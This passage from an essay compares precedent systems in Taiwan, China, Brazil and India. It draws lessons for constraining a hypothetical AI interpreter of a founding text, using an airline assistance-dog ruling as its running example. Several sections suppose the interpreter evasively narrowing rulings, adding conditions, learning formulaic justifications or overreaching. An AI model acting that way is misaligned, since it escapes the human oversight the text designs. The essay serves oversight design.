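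Facts that the founders leave off the list need similar care. "The outcome did not depend on the leash" is safer than "The leash is irrelevant" because a future aircraft might have cabin equipment that a loose animal could damage. The safer wording prevents the interpreter from reading a leash condition back into the old case, but still lets it consider the new equipment as a new fact. The interpreter could misuse that freedom with the sore paw, so that fact would still need a resolved variant.

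## Official rule summaries: Taiwan's abolished precedents and China's guiding cases

Someone still has to turn a list of material facts into a rule. The founders could do that themselves by attaching an official rule summary to the airline ruling: "A passenger carrier that refuses a disabled passenger's assistance animal discriminates against her." The summary has no leash requirement, so an interpreter that adds one contradicts the text. Under the rule model of precedent, that sentence is the part of the ruling that binds later courts.

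Taiwan's top courts used summaries like this for about ninety years, until the legislature abolished the system. China's Supreme People's Court gives its summaries weaker force, and Brazil's top courts issue similar statements called binding theses.

### How a judgment became a panli

Taiwan has two courts of final appeal, the Supreme Court for civil and criminal cases and the Supreme Administrative Court for administrative disputes. Each designated some of its own judgments as *panli*, usually translated as "precedents". In *什麼是大法庭制度*, a guide for the public, Yang (楊, 2023) gives an example from 1952, under which a private document has formal weight as evidence only if it is genuine and free of defects. A court considers whether the document's contents bear on the dispute only after it passes that test. A judge can apply this rule without knowing who signed the document or what the parties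 disputed.

In *釋字第六八七號解釋部分不同意見書*, a partial dissent from 2011, Justices Hsu (許) and Lin (林) describe how the Supreme Court selected precedents. Five judges picked suitable judgments, and a review group chosen by the court's president decided which to keep. The judges of the civil or criminal divisions, or of both together, then voted. Two-thirds had to attend, and a majority of those present had to agree. The review group could change the wording, so the judges might vote on a text that differed from what the original panel had written.

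The courts then circulated a short abstract of the legal point. Judges cited the abstract, and a judgment conflicted with a panli (precedent) mainly if it conflicted with the abstract. A later edition of the Supreme Court's collection included the full judgments. Hsu and Lin welcomed the change because it helped judges compare the facts, but the abstract kept its special force.

### Why judges rarely risked narrowing them

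A judgment that conflicted with a panli counted as an error of law, so the losing party could appeal or ask a court to reopen the case. The top courts had established this rule in other panli. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan Establishes Grand Chamber for Consistent Legal Interpretation of Court Decisions* (2020) calls panli "de facto" binding on lower courts, a common view among lawyers because panli were not statutes.

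Hsu and Lin thought the label had lost its meaning. They pointed to the judge whose petition they were considering. While on probation, this judge had explained in detail in a judgment why a Supreme Court panli should apply more narrowly. Reviewers failed the judge's written work, partly for narrowing the panli, and the civil service commission rejected the judge's appeal. The two justices added that a higher court could send a case back because the judgment conflicted with a panli, without answering the lower judge's reasons.

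So Taiwanese judges had strong incentives not to depart from panli, but these came from appeals and personnel reviews at least as much as from the wording of the abstracts. An AI interpreter whose decisions nobody can appeal would have a summary's wording to follow but no such enforcement. Taiwan's experience is therefore weak evidence that a summary would restrain such an interpreter.

The system also made it easier to ignore judgments that the courts had not selected. If a party relied on an ordinary Supreme Court judgment, a judge could reply that it was not a panli and did not bind anyone else. Hsu and Lin suspected that panli might encourage disagreement in this way, though they left the question to empirical research. Founders who write summaries for only some reference rulings could create the same problem, because the interpreter may treat the others as less important. They should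 either summarise every ruling or say that a missing summary makes no difference.

### A summary applied where its reason is missing

Taiwan's Insurance Act requires a person who insures the same risk with several companies to tell each company about the others. If the person deliberately fails to do so, the contract is void. This rule makes sense for property, because someone who insures a house twice for its full value could collect double if it burns down, and insurance should only compensate for the loss.

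In 1987 the Supreme Court applied the rule to personal insurance (life, health and accident), and the decision became a panli. According to the text quoted in the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 576* (2004), a customer who hid an earlier policy from a second insurer lost the second policy but kept the first. The text defined multiple insurance but did not specify which kinds of insurance it covered.

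In 1995 and 1996, another customer bought travel accident and life policies from several companies, which refused to pay when the customer claimed. The High Court cited the panli and held that only the first policy was valid, and the Supreme Court agreed. In 2004 the justices who then reviewed constitutional questions decided that the statutory rule did not apply to personal insurance, because nobody can put a price on a life and so there is no objective loss that a payment could exceed. They held that the panli restricted freedom of contract without a basis in the statute, and they ended its effect.

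In a separate opinion, *釋字576號解釋協同意見書*, Justices Lin (林), Hsu (許) and Yang (楊) criticised the whole panli system. They observed that courts often applied panli as general norms, without regard to the cases they came from. They wanted a panli to bind only in cases with similar facts, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a court was treating like cases alike. They also praised the majority for going back to the original dispute, because the abstract did not show that the dispute was about personal insurance.

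The facts explain what the 1987 court did, but limiting the panli to similar facts would not have helped this customer, whose case was also about personal insurance. A judge who had seen only the abstract, however, could have read it as a rule about property insurance and ruled for the customer.

A stated reason would probably have helped more. If the abstract had ended with "because nobody should collect more than they lost", the judges who selected it might have asked how a dead person's family could be overpaid. They could still have missed the problem, but a later court could at least have read the reason. The case shows drafters that a summary that prevents narrowing can also spread a mistake efficiently. The panli remained in force until 2004, and a mistaken reference ruling would last longer because the interpreter is not allowed to overrule it.

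### Legislation by judges

Taiwan's constitution requires judges to decide independently, according to law. Lin and colleagues argued that panli threatened both this independence and the separation of powers. A government agency needs as much legislative authority to issue general regulations as the subject requires. The courts' abstracts worked much like regulations but had no such authority. The three justices called the system disguised judicial lawmaking and a way for the top courts to control legal opinion.

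Hsu and Lin argued that this objection does not apply to common-law courts, which also make law that binds lower courts. They said a common-law court makes a precedent while deciding a dispute that the parties have brought to it, and later judges can compare the facts. A panli got its additional force afterwards, from a meeting that was part of court administration. Baker McKenzie notes a related complaint, that the parties could not take part.

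*試論判例作為民法第1條之習慣法* (2010), a defence of panli, gives the strongest reply in Taiwan's debate. Article 1 of the Civil Code lets courts apply custom where no statute covers a civil matter. The paper argues that custom in the old sense has become an almost empty category, and that customary law can now arise only through case law. It concludes that the legal view in a panli's abstract should rank as customary law. On this account, judges are using a source of law that the legislature has already recognised.

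This reply works best when a panli fills a gap in the statutes. It is harder to apply to the insurance panli, which interpreted a statute and got it wrong, and it does not obviously cover criminal or administrative law. A more modest defence is that people could challenge panli. As Yang explains, the constitutional justices treated panli like government orders, so a person who lost a case because of one could ask the justices to review it, as the insurance customer did.

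The objection is much weaker against founders, because they are the lawmakers and may write general rules. It applies again if the AI interpreter can write official summaries of its own decisions. An interpreter whose idea of disability has drifted could then turn one doubtful decision into a general rule that later copies of the interpreter would have to follow. Founders should reserve the power to issue binding summaries for themselves and for whoever is authorized to amend the founding text.

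### What replaced the panli

The legislature passed the reform on 7 December 2018 (Taipei Times, 2018), and it took effect on 4 July 2019. Yang explains that under the amended Court Organization Act, courts had to stop applying any panli whose full judgment no longer existed, as with some of the oldest. Every other panli became an ordinary judgment of the top court, and judges could still consult its facts and reasoning.

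Ending the authority of summaries whose cases had disappeared makes sense if a precedent binds only in similar cases, because nobody can compare a new case with a lost one. For a drafter who fears that the interpreter will add conditions, it is safer to keep the record and state that the ruling doesn't depend on the first passenger's dog being on a leash. Destroying the record would also prevent the interpreter from citing the leash, but the remaining sentence would then work like an ordinary statute, and people checking for drift would have no decided case to test the interpreter against.

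Since the reform, each top court settles disagreements about the law through grand chambers. The Supreme Court has an eleven-judge chamber for civil law and another for criminal law, and the Supreme Administrative Court has one nine-judge chamber. According to the Judicial Yuan's *Introduction to the Grand Chamber*, a grand chamber must hear oral argument and answers only the legal question. The ordinary panel that referred the question must follow that answer when it decides the case. Mondaq's *Grand Chambers Are Established at Courts of Final Appeals* notes that the two courts had held only a handful of hearings since 1927.

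A grand chamber's answer formally binds only in the case that raised it. Chen (陳, 2025), in *統一解釋法律之權限行使及其分權*, contrasts this with the general effect of a unifying interpretation by the constitutional justices. The influence on later cases comes from a separate duty, which requires a panel of a top court to refer the question to the grand chamber if it wants to depart from one of the court's earlier judgments. The panel must first ask other panels for comments, and they have thirty days to reply. According to Mondaq, silence counts as support for the existing view. Lower courts are formally free to disagree with a grand chamber, but they can expect a reversal on appeal.

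Founders could borrow the duty to refer. An AI interpreter that wanted to depart from the accepted reading of a reference ruling would have to stop and put the question to a human panel, and the old reading would stand if the panel did not respond. This would make open changes difficult but do less to prevent evasive narrowing, because a court has to refer a question only if it recognises that its view differs. An interpreter that adds a leash condition will say that it is following the old ruling. In Taiwan a party can ask the panel hearing the case to refer the question, but that panel still makes the referral. The founders would need to let the losing party or an outside monitor go to the human panel directly.

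### China's guiding cases

China's Supreme People's Court set up its guiding case system in November 2010. The court selects final judgments from courts at any level, edits them and publishes them in a standard format. Each guiding case begins with "main points of adjudication", which state a rule in one or more sentences. It also includes the relevant statutes, the basic facts, the result and the reasons. Readers therefore get the facts and the rule together, unlike most readers of Taiwan's abstracts.

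Under the 2010 provisions, courts "should refer to" guiding cases when they decide similar ones. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2015 implementing rules, a case is similar if it resembles the guiding case both in its basic facts and in how the law applies. The judge should then decide it by reference to the guiding case's main points, which makes them the operative part. The judge cites them among the reasons for the judgment but may not cite them as its legal basis. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must say whether the court followed it and why.

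In China's Guiding Case No. 24, a driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing. Her osteoporosis had made the injury worse, so the trial court reduced part of her compensation by a quarter. The appeal court restored the full amount. The guiding case's main point is that if the victim of a traffic accident was not at fault, her physical condition is no legal ground for reducing the driver's liability.

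This sentence applies to any physical condition and doesn't mention the crossing, so some added requirements are hard to defend. But a judge reaches it only after finding that the two cases are similar, and can say at that stage that the basic facts differ because the new victim was walking along a road with no crossing. The similarity test can then make the crossing a requirement, even though the summary was supposed to exclude such requirements.

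The similarity test also has advantages. A Chinese judge who thinks a main point would produce an absurd result can lawfully avoid applying it, while a Taiwanese judge in the same position risked a reversal. The duty to respond to the parties also makes some evasions visible. But these rules don't show how judges behave, and the weakness in the similarity test's wording is not evidence that Chinese courts often exploit that weakness.

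In February 2024 the Supreme People's Court opened the People's Court Case Database, which contains the guiding cases and many more "reference cases" that the court has reviewed. Judges must search it when they hear a case. They may use a reference case in their reasoning but not as the legal basis for a judgment. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close match for a new dispute, but it also gives a judge who dislikes one case a better chance of finding another that seems closer. An AI interpreter could search the whole collection for such a case in seconds.

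### Writing a summary for the airline ruling

The founders' summary of the airline ruling should avoid a separate similarity test. If the summary applies whenever a passenger carrier refuses a disabled passenger's assistance animal, the interpreter can't first test whether the new passenger is "similar" to the old one. This wording covers the unleashed dog and a dog refused by a railway. It also covers the dog with the sore paw, so an interpreter that sides with the airline must add an exception that isn't in the text.

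The summary also covers the infected dog, the same kind of over-application as in the insurance cases. An interpreter trying to avoid this result will probably reinterpret the summary's words. It could argue that a sick dog cannot assist anyone and so is not an "assistance animal", or that making the passenger wait for a later flight is not "refusing" the dog. Either argument might produce a sensible result here, but it would also work against the dog with the sore paw. A summary moves much of the argument from the facts of the old case to the definitions of the summary's words, and a skilled interpreter can narrow a definition too, as the IRS did with "regular place of business".

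Adding the reason and its limit makes the summary longer but safer: "A passenger carrier that refuses a disabled passenger's assistance animal discriminates against her, because she cannot travel without it, unless carrying it would endanger people on board." The founders should also say what happens when the words and the reason conflict. Always following the words would repeat the mistake of the insurance panli, but the summary adds little if the interpreter may set the words aside whenever it thinks the reason is weak.

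A middle course is to let the interpreter decline to apply the summary only if the stated reason is completely absent. For example, if a passenger brings her assistance dog to the check-in desk but isn't flying that day, refusing to put the dog on the plane does not stop her from travelling. This test would have excluded life insurance from a rule against collecting more than one's loss. It would not exclude the dog with the sore paw, because the passenger still cannot travel without it. To exclude that dog, the interpreter would have to claim that she can, and anyone could check that claim.

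## A duty to justify every distinction: Brazil's procedure code

Founders can require the interpreter to show in writing why a new case is different whenever it declines to follow a reference ruling. People can then check its reason, such as a claim that a passenger could travel without her dog, which they couldn't do if it simply announced that the airline ruling "does not apply here". Brazil put a rule like this into its 2015 Code of Civil Procedure.

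### What a judge has to show

Article 489 of the code lists six defects that make a judgment count as having no reasons (Câmara dos Deputados, 2015). Two concern precedent. Under item V, a judge who relies on a precedent or an official summary must identify its "determining grounds" and show that the present case fits them. Under item VI, a judge who declines to follow a precedent, summary or body of case law that a party has cited must show that the case is distinct or that the precedent is no longer good law.

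Item V directs the judge to the precedent's grounds, but item VI requires only a distinction, which need not bear on those grounds. On a literal reading, "this dog has a sore paw" would be enough. Item III helps a little because it rules out reasons that could justify any other decision. It excludes "the circumstances here are special" but not the sore paw, which is specific to this dog.

Item VI also applies only when a party has cited the precedent, and a passenger without a lawyer may not know about the airline ruling. Founders should apply the duty whether or not anyone cites the ruling, since an AI interpreter can search all the reference rulings itself.

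### Binding theses

Article 927 lists the decisions that judges must follow, including binding summaries and the results of several test-case procedures (Andrade and Mota, 2026, *Quais os critérios de aplicação do distinguishing para afastar um precedente vinculante?*). The Supreme Federal Court, which rules on the constitution, can adopt a binding summary by a two-thirds vote after repeated decisions on the same question. The summary then binds all other courts and the public administration.

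Binding theses come from repetitive appeals. When many cases raise the same legal question, a top court picks two or more of them, usually suspends the rest, and answers the question in a short general statement, called a thesis. Judges apply the thesis to the suspended cases and to later ones. A party whose case is suspended can argue that it raises a different question and ask the court to let it proceed.

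The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, has tried to tighten the rules on distinguishing. Under the CNJ's *Recomendação n. 134, de 9 de setembro de 2022* (2022), a judge should distinguish only exceptionally, on a material difference that is "relevant and indisputable", and should explain how that difference displaces the precedent's ratio. The CNJ considers it improper to distinguish in order to refuse a settled thesis or overrule one indirectly. It treats such misuse as a defect under item VI, and a higher court can annul the judgment on that ground. Item VI itself does not require judges to connect the difference to the precedent's reason, as the recommendation does, but the recommendation is guidance and not a statute.

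Another part of the same document nearly undoes this by saying that a thesis should bind only on the grounds the top court analysed. A later judge may depart from it by adopting a ground the court did not address. That is fair to litigants whose best argument nobody has heard, but an AI interpreter can keep producing new arguments, and any of them could release it from the ruling. The CNJ also recommends that courts record every argument they heard for and against a thesis, which leaves fewer that count as new. Founders could likewise attach to the airline ruling the arguments they considered and rejected.

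### The unregistered drug

In 2018 the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which has the last word on federal statutes, decided whether health insurers must pay for drugs that Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, has not registered. *A técnica da distinção no sistema de precedentes brasileiro* (Barguena, 2023) describes one of the two test cases, in which a patient with cirrhosis caused by hepatitis C wanted her insurer to pay for an unregistered drug. Two lower courts had ruled for her. The STJ ruled for the insurer and fixed the thesis that health-plan operators need not supply such drugs. It reasoned that the state uses registration to ensure that drugs are safe and effective, and that a court can't order an insurer to import an unregistered drug because doing so is an offence under health law.

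Another patient later asked her insurer to pay for enasidenib, which was also unregistered. The trial judge ruled against her, but in May 2022 the São Paulo state court of appeal reversed that decision. It acknowledged the thesis but held that her case was different because her disease was rare, doctors outside Brazil used the drug widely, and the US regulator had approved it in 2017. It also cited the right to health and human dignity.

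This explanation is specific enough that it would probably satisfy item VI, but it answers the reasons for the thesis less well. American approval is evidence that the drug is safe, but it is a difference between the cases only if the hepatitis drug had no foreign approval, which a reviewer would need to check. Rarity matters only indirectly. The court could have argued that companies have little incentive to register a drug for a handful of patients, so a missing registration is weaker evidence about safety. Neither fact answers the STJ's second reason, since importing the drug would still have been an offence. The STJ had already weighed the right to health in 2018, so that was not new either.

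The 2018 judgment pointed to a better distinction, because it required registration *or authorisation* by ANVISA. If ANVISA had authorised this patient to import her drug, the import would have been legal and the regulator would have had a chance to consider it. A court required to answer both of the STJ's reasons would have had to ask whether ANVISA had authorised the import.

A second case from Barguena's study includes both good and bad distinctions. An STJ thesis halves the compensation a railway owes for moral harm when it failed to fence and monitor its line but the victim carelessly crossed in an unsuitable place. In 2021 the São Paulo court refused to reduce a railway's liability. Barguena describes the court's reasoning but does not evaluate it, so the verdicts in the table are open to dispute.

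| Case | Difference the court relied on | Does it matter under the thesis's own reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | The disease is rare | Only indirectly |
| Drug | Use abroad and US approval | Yes on safety, no on the import offence |
| Railway | No signs, walls or fences | No, the first line also lacked signs and proper barriers |
| Railway | The company had broken an agreement to build fences | No, the thesis already assumes the railway was at fault |
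| Railway | No proof that the victim was careless | Yes, unless crossing there was careless in itself |

The railway case depends on the last row. The court accepted that the track was unsuitable for pedestrians, and the thesis can be read to mean that crossing in such a place is itself the carelessness. On that reading, the court added a condition when it asked for further proof, such as evidence that the victim was drunk. The three differences look equally solid in the judgment, and a reader has to go back to the original case to see that two of them don't support the distinction.

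### When the explanation costs nothing

Barguena adapts an example from Neil Duxbury to show how a duty to explain can expose a bad distinction. A father gives his son a phone for coming top of the class, and the son's marks then fall because he is always on it. When the daughter comes top, the father worries that her marks will fall too, but he tells her she can't have a phone because she is a girl. That reason is easy to reject, because the first decision had nothing to do with the child's sex. A more skilful father would have given a reason that is harder to reject, such as that her class was easier.

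So a duty to give reasons will not, on its own, expose much beyond clumsy evasions, and a language model that can defend almost any distinction would make few of them. The founders should require claims that someone else can check. For every distinction, the interpreter would have to identify the new fact, confirm that it was absent from the reference ruling and its resolved variants, and say which part of the ruling's stated reason no longer holds because of it. For example, a vet could check such a claim about the infected dog.

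In the case of the sore paw, the interpreter might argue persuasively and at length that a limping dog could slow down an evacuation. The requirement has at least turned a vague appeal to illness into a claim about aircraft safety. But if the interpreter also judges whether its own claim is good enough, it will still keep the dog off the plane.

The founders must also decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the dog has an unfamiliar skin disease, and vets don't know whether people can catch it. The airline must carry the dog if the interpreter has to prove that the difference matters, but may refuse if the passenger has to prove that it doesn't. The US Supreme Court in effect chose the second rule in *Egbert*, where uncertainty about the effects of a damages claim was enough to defeat it. The CNJ's "indisputable" standard goes to the other extreme, since one vet's eccentric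 opinion could force the airline to carry a contagious dog. A sensible default is that the interpreter must show the difference probably matters under the stated reason. Where people might die, a realistic possibility that it matters could be enough.

### Who checks the explanation

Brazil has a remedy for some kinds of disobedience called the *reclamação*, or complaint. If a court ignores a binding summary, the losing party can file one directly with the Supreme Federal Court without first going through the ordinary appeals.

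This route is now mostly closed for theses from repetitive appeals. Congress narrowed it in 2016, before the new code took effect, but the amended text still suggested that parties could complain once they had used up their ordinary appeals. In February 2020 a majority of the STJ's Special Court held that, even after those appeals, parties could not complain to the STJ about its repetitive-appeal theses. The Supreme Federal Court still accepts some complaints about its own theses. Fernandes (2021), who compared complaints to the STJ in 2018 with those of the next two years, thinks the STJ was mainly reacting to the number of cases. After the ruling, lawyers tended to use the remaining grounds for complaint to argue about the same theses.

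The insurer in the drug case could still try an ordinary appeal to the STJ. Before the appeal gets there, the state court may have to reconsider a judgment that conflicts with a thesis, and the CNJ recommends that it keep the judgment only if it finds a distinction or relies on legal grounds the STJ never addressed. An appeal is harder for a patient when the state court has applied the thesis to her. The STJ has held that if the state court won't forward her appeal because its judgment matches the thesis, any correction is up to the state court.

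A complaint also cannot challenge the top court's own judgments, according to *Jurisprudência em Teses*, the STJ's digest of its case law. The same would be true of an AI interpreter with the final say, which is another reason for an outside human panel like the one suggested by Taiwan's duty to refer.

That panel could be overwhelmed faster than the STJ was, because an AI interpreter may decide far more cases. But it wouldn't have to read every case. Barguena noticed that after one judgment distinguishes a thesis, later judgments that depart from it repeat the same arguments. The CNJ recommends using the test-case procedure for possible distinctions too, so that a court decides a few cases and suspends others that raise the same difference. The human panel could likewise rule once on sore paws, and its answer would become a new resolved variant.

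### What the figures can tell

Barguena searched for São Paulo appeal judgments from March 2020 to March 2023 whose headnotes contained the English word "distinguish" or "distinguishing", and found 429. In most of them, the court refused a party's request to distinguish a precedent, so judges there do not accept every distinction that a lawyer proposes. But a judge who quietly ignores a thesis would not put "distinguishing" in the headnote, so the search would miss the worst evasions. Judges may also have been too quick to reject some justified distinctions.

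Andrade and Mota studied private-law judgments of the Ceará state court from March 2024 to February 2025. They conclude that the court distinguishes binding precedents when the facts don't match, as the CNJ recommends. Occasionally it also distinguishes a precedent because applying it would not serve its purpose, or because its wording implies that it doesn't cover the case. This is encouraging, though a judgment can follow the recommended form and still rely on a poor distinction, as happened in the railway case.

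They also cite national figures on appeals. In the top courts, appeals within the same court rose from 25.6% of decisions in 2016 to 46% in 2023. Appeals from the state appeal courts to higher courts rose from 14% in 2020 to 19.4% in 2023. The code was supposed to make results more predictable, which should give people less reason to appeal. But the figures cover every kind of dispute, so they are weak evidence of how often judges evade a thesis.

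### What the duty costs

Some of the disagreement about article 489 is over how much time judges need to spend explaining their decisions. Item IV requires a judge to address every argument that could undermine the conclusion. *The motivation of judicial decisions in the contemporary Brazilian procedural law* (Longato, 2020) rejects the view that this means answering everything the parties say. An AI interpreter could easily answer everything, but the human panel would then have to find the important paragraph among hundreds. Founders should limit the length of a justification, or at least require the main claim to come first.

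Another likely problem is formulaic compliance. If the interpreter must name the part of the stated reason that fails, it may learn to write "this endangers people on board" every time. The panel can catch this only if it asks for evidence of the danger and sometimes rejects the claim.

The duty may also discourage good distinctions. Barguena reports that some Brazilian scholars fear judges will apply theses mechanically, without looking at what is unusual about a case. Item V also requires judges to explain why they apply a thesis, but the CNJ's warnings are aimed mostly at judges who depart from one. An AI interpreter has no career to protect, but if its developers train it on the distinctions that the panel rejected, it may learn that following the ruling is always safer, and so let the infected dog fly. The panel should therefore also review cases in which the interpreter refused to distinguish,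 and correct any mistakes.

Some scholars see a use even for bad distinctions. Barguena cites Luiz Guilherme Marinoni, who thinks frequent distinguishing shows the top court that lawyers and judges no longer accept a precedent, and Patrícia Perrone, who thinks overruling can begin with this kind of erosion. Founders who suppress every evasion would lose that warning. Ricardo Chamon prefers signalling, in which a court warns that a precedent may be due for change. An AI interpreter could do something similar by following the ruling and sending a public objection to whoever may amend the founding text.

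## Decided examples attached to a rule: the Indian Penal Code

A duty to justify distinctions applies only after the interpreter has drawn one. Founders can act earlier by attaching resolved variants to the ruling. The Indian Penal Code of 1860, which was India's criminal code for more than 160 years, did something similar. Many of its sections state a general rule and then apply it to short invented cases, called illustrations. An illustration differs from a resolved variant in that it applies a rule rather than changing the facts of a decided case. But the Code often gives several illustrations in a row that share most of their facts, and these work much like variants.

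### Why Macaulay added examples

The British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay led the commission that drafted the Code, and historians treat him as its author. The commission sent its draft to the Governor-General of India in October 1837 with an explanatory letter. Ollikainen-Read (2025), in *Jeremy Bentham and the Communication of Legal Authority*, quotes much of what Macaulay wrote about the illustrations in that letter.

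He wanted laws to be both precise and easy to understand, but often couldn't do both in one sentence. So he made the definitions exact, even when this made them hard to read, and added illustrations wherever the wording might confuse an ordinary reader. In one, A covers a pit with sticks and turf, intending to kill someone. Z thinks the ground is firm, steps on it, falls in and dies, and A has committed culpable homicide. The example adds nothing to the rule, but it shows readers that a person can commit this offence without touching the victim.

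Macaulay also wanted to keep power away from judges. He thought that a legislature that writes vague laws hands its job to the courts, and he called the illustrations "cases decided not by the judges but by the legislature". Founders would want resolved variants for the same reason. But Macaulay added that the illustrations were never meant to fill gaps in the written law or to strain its meaning. He gave the rule priority over its illustrations, and later courts did too.

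He expected the list to grow as judges reported their doubts about the Code and the legislature settled the reasonable ones in the next edition, often by adding an illustration. He hoped this would stop the same question, or any similar one, from causing disagreement again. That was too optimistic. Courts have had to clarify parts of the Code ever since it came into force, according to a book review on the blog Law and Other Things.

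The 1837 draft also had an appendix of notes that gave reasons for provisions whose purpose wasn't obvious. The legislature left the notes out when it enacted the Code. But some of the illustrations contain a short reason, and these are the most useful for a drafter to study.

### Theft, one fact at a time

Under section 378 of the Code, a person commits theft if he moves someone's property, intending to take it dishonestly out of that person's possession without consent. The section has sixteen illustrations, and the table summarises eight of them. Several of those eight appear in the text on the legal database Indian Kanoon, and Legal Service India's *Theft* quotes the one about the bullock.

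| Illustration | Theft? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonestly takes Z's ring from a table in Z's house | yes | Z possesses the ring |
| A finds a ring on the high road | no | nobody possesses it |
| A hides Z's ring, planning to collect and sell it later | yes | A has already moved it |
| Z's servant runs away with the silver plate in his care | yes | Z still possesses the plate |
| A warehouse keeper sells the plate Z left with him | no | Z no longer possesses it |
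| A drives off a bullock that is carrying treasure | yes | moving the animal moves the treasure |
| A takes his own watch back from a jeweller by force | no | he owes the jeweller nothing |
| A takes back the watch without paying for its repair | yes | the jeweller holds it as security |

The first two ring cases have different outcomes, and the reason given in the text is possession. In section 378(h) the ring is back on Z's table, but A is afraid of a search, so he hides it where Z will probably never find it. He has not yet got away with the ring, but he committed theft when he first moved it. Because of this illustration, a judge could not narrow the law by requiring that a thief escape with the property.

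The servant and the warehouse keeper both betray Z's trust and carry off his silver plate, but only the servant commits theft. The keeper may have committed a different crime, criminal breach of trust. The warehouse case therefore shows that betrayal isn't what makes the servant's act theft, as someone who had read only the servant's case might assume. The warehouse illustration explains that the plate was not in Z's possession, so nobody could take it out of his possession. Without that explanation, a judge could claim that some other difference between the cases mattered, such as the fact that the servant runs away and the keeper doesn't.

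The two watch cases are the best pair in the section. A owns the watch in both, so ownership can't explain the different outcomes. The only important change is an unpaid bill, which gives the jeweller a right to keep the watch. The pair shows that a man can steal his own property, which few people would guess from the definition.

Even sixteen illustrations leave gaps. A ring on a café table is neither in someone's house nor lying on the road, so a court has to decide whether the café owner possesses it. But the court at least knows to ask about possession, because the illustrations repeatedly deal with it.

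India replaced the Code with the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita of 2023, which defines theft in section 303. The text on Lawgist has the same warehouse keeper and rings. Pakistan's penal code, reproduced in the legal database of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, keeps them too. New illustrations are much rarer. According to SCC Online's *illustrations to statutory provisions and their treatment*, they are conspicuously absent from Indian statutes passed after 1950. Indian legislators have kept the old examples but seem to have lost interest in writing new ones.

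### When an example seems to conflict with its rule

The AI interpreter might say that a resolved variant doesn't fit the ruling it belongs to. Judges in the Straits Settlements, a British colony that included Singapore, said the same about an illustration in their law of evidence. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Britain's colonies, corrected them in *Mahomed Syedol Ariffin v Yeoh Ooi Gark* (1916).

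A young man had mortgaged his share of his late father's property to a moneylender. When the moneylender sued him for about 29,500 dollars, he replied that he had been under age when he signed. His father had recorded his children's births in a family book, and according to that record the son was 17 at the time of the mortgages. The outcome depended on whether the court could consider the book. Under the colony's evidence law, a dead person's statement was admissible if it related to "the existence of any relationship by blood, marriage, or adoption". In an illustration attached to the rule, a letter from A's dead father announcing A's birth on a certain date is relevant to the question of when A was born.

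A family book is much like a letter, yet the colonial courts refused to admit it. They preferred the narrower English rule on such statements and held that the illustration did not illustrate the section. They trusted their own idea of what evidence law should be more than the example. An AI interpreter whose idea of disability had drifted could treat a variant the same way.

The Privy Council reversed the decision. It said that courts must accept an illustration if they can, and may not reject it because it clashes with ideas from another legal system. They should assume that an illustration contradicts its own section only as "the very last resort". The Privy Council then reconciled the two by reasoning that a blood relationship begins at birth, so a statement about the date of birth is a statement about the relationship. It admitted the book, and the moneylender lost.

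Later cases collected by SCC Online limit this approach. The Allahabad High Court held in 1924 that an illustration can clear up a doubtful section but must give way if the two conflict. The Privy Council said in 1937 that an illustration can't change the words of a section, and in 1949 that it can neither extend nor restrict them, especially if this would take away a right they plainly give. In *Shambu Nath Mehra v State of Ajmer* (1956), the Indian Supreme Court added that a section can cover more than its illustration shows. These cases are consistent if a court may use an illustration to choose among the meanings a section's words can bear, but not to give them any other meaning.

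Founders should not copy the principle that an example gives way when it conflicts with the rule, because the AI interpreter would decide when the two conflict. It could read "refuses" very narrowly, declare that a variant contradicts the ruling, and ignore the variant. The founding text should therefore state that each variant is a reference ruling in its own right and decides its own facts, even if it seems to conflict with the main ruling or its summary. The interpreter would then also have to follow a carelessly written variant, but the damage should be small because each variant settles only its own facts and cases at least as strong.

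### Six variants for the airline ruling

When founders vary the facts of a ruling and expect the passenger to keep winning, they can change many facts at once, since the earlier calculations showed that such a variant also settles the cases with only some of the changes. If they expect the outcome to flip, they should change only one fact. Otherwise nobody will know which change flipped it, and the interpreter can choose any of them as the reason.

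In the original case, the airline's conduct was discrimination because the passenger cannot travel without her dog and the dog endangers nobody on board. Each variant below changes only the listed facts of the case it starts from.

| Variant | Changed facts | Discrimination? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unleashed dog | The passenger uses a wheelchair. Her dog has no leash or ticket, because it fetches things for her and stays beside her | yes | She still needs the dog, and it still endangers nobody |
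| Sore paw | The unleashed dog also has a sore paw, and she gave no notice that she was bringing it. There is room for it | yes | None of this makes the dog dangerous or lets her travel without it |
| Infected dog | The original dog has a serious disease that other passengers could catch | no | Carrying it would endanger people on board |
| Pet | The original dog is a pet, and the passenger can travel without it | no | Refusing the dog does not stop her from travelling |
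| Railway | A railway refuses the unleashed dog | yes | The refusal stops her from travelling, just as it would at an airport |
| Next day | The airline offers to carry her and the unleashed dog tomorrow | yes | She still cannot take the flight she booked |

The sentence "No leash or ticket, because it fetches things" in the first row needs repair before the founders use it, because it explains the missing leash but not the missing ticket. An interpreter could exploit that confusion, so the final text should say separately that she bought no ticket for the dog and that the airline did not ask for one.

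The unleashed-dog variant removes the incidental facts that helped the original passenger and states that the leash is missing. The sore-paw variant adds facts that an interpreter may be tempted to rely on. One is the lack of advance notice, which sounds like a good reason to refuse an animal and would be one if the crew had no space left. The variant therefore specifies that there is room.

The infected dog is a near case with the opposite result. This dog has a leash and everything else that helped the first passenger, but the airline wins because the dog is infected. Together with the sore paw, this case shows the interpreter that illness matters only if it makes the dog dangerous. It also protects people from an interpreter that follows the ruling too faithfully and lets the infected dog fly.

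A variant that goes the other way is risky, though, because the interpreter can use it as a precedent in the airline's favor. If the next dog has a mild ear infection that people can't catch, the interpreter could point out that this dog is "infected" too. The founders should therefore describe the facts of such a variant narrowly, for example as "a serious disease that other passengers could catch" rather than "an infection", which is much easier to stretch.

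The pet variant tests the other half of the reason, the passenger's need for the dog. The last two variants deal with wording, the railway variant by stopping the interpreter from limiting the ruling to airlines, and the next-day variant by stopping it from arguing that a delay is not a refusal.

Each variant needs its own reason, even if this looks repetitive. Without one, the interpreter could say that the passenger with the pet lost because pets are dirty, and then apply that reason to assistance dogs.

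### Why the leash needs care

A US Department of Transportation (2020) rule allows airlines to require that service animals wear a harness, leash or other tether on board. A proposal on the department's website would generally require a tether but recognise that a disability, or the help a dog gives, may justify going without one.

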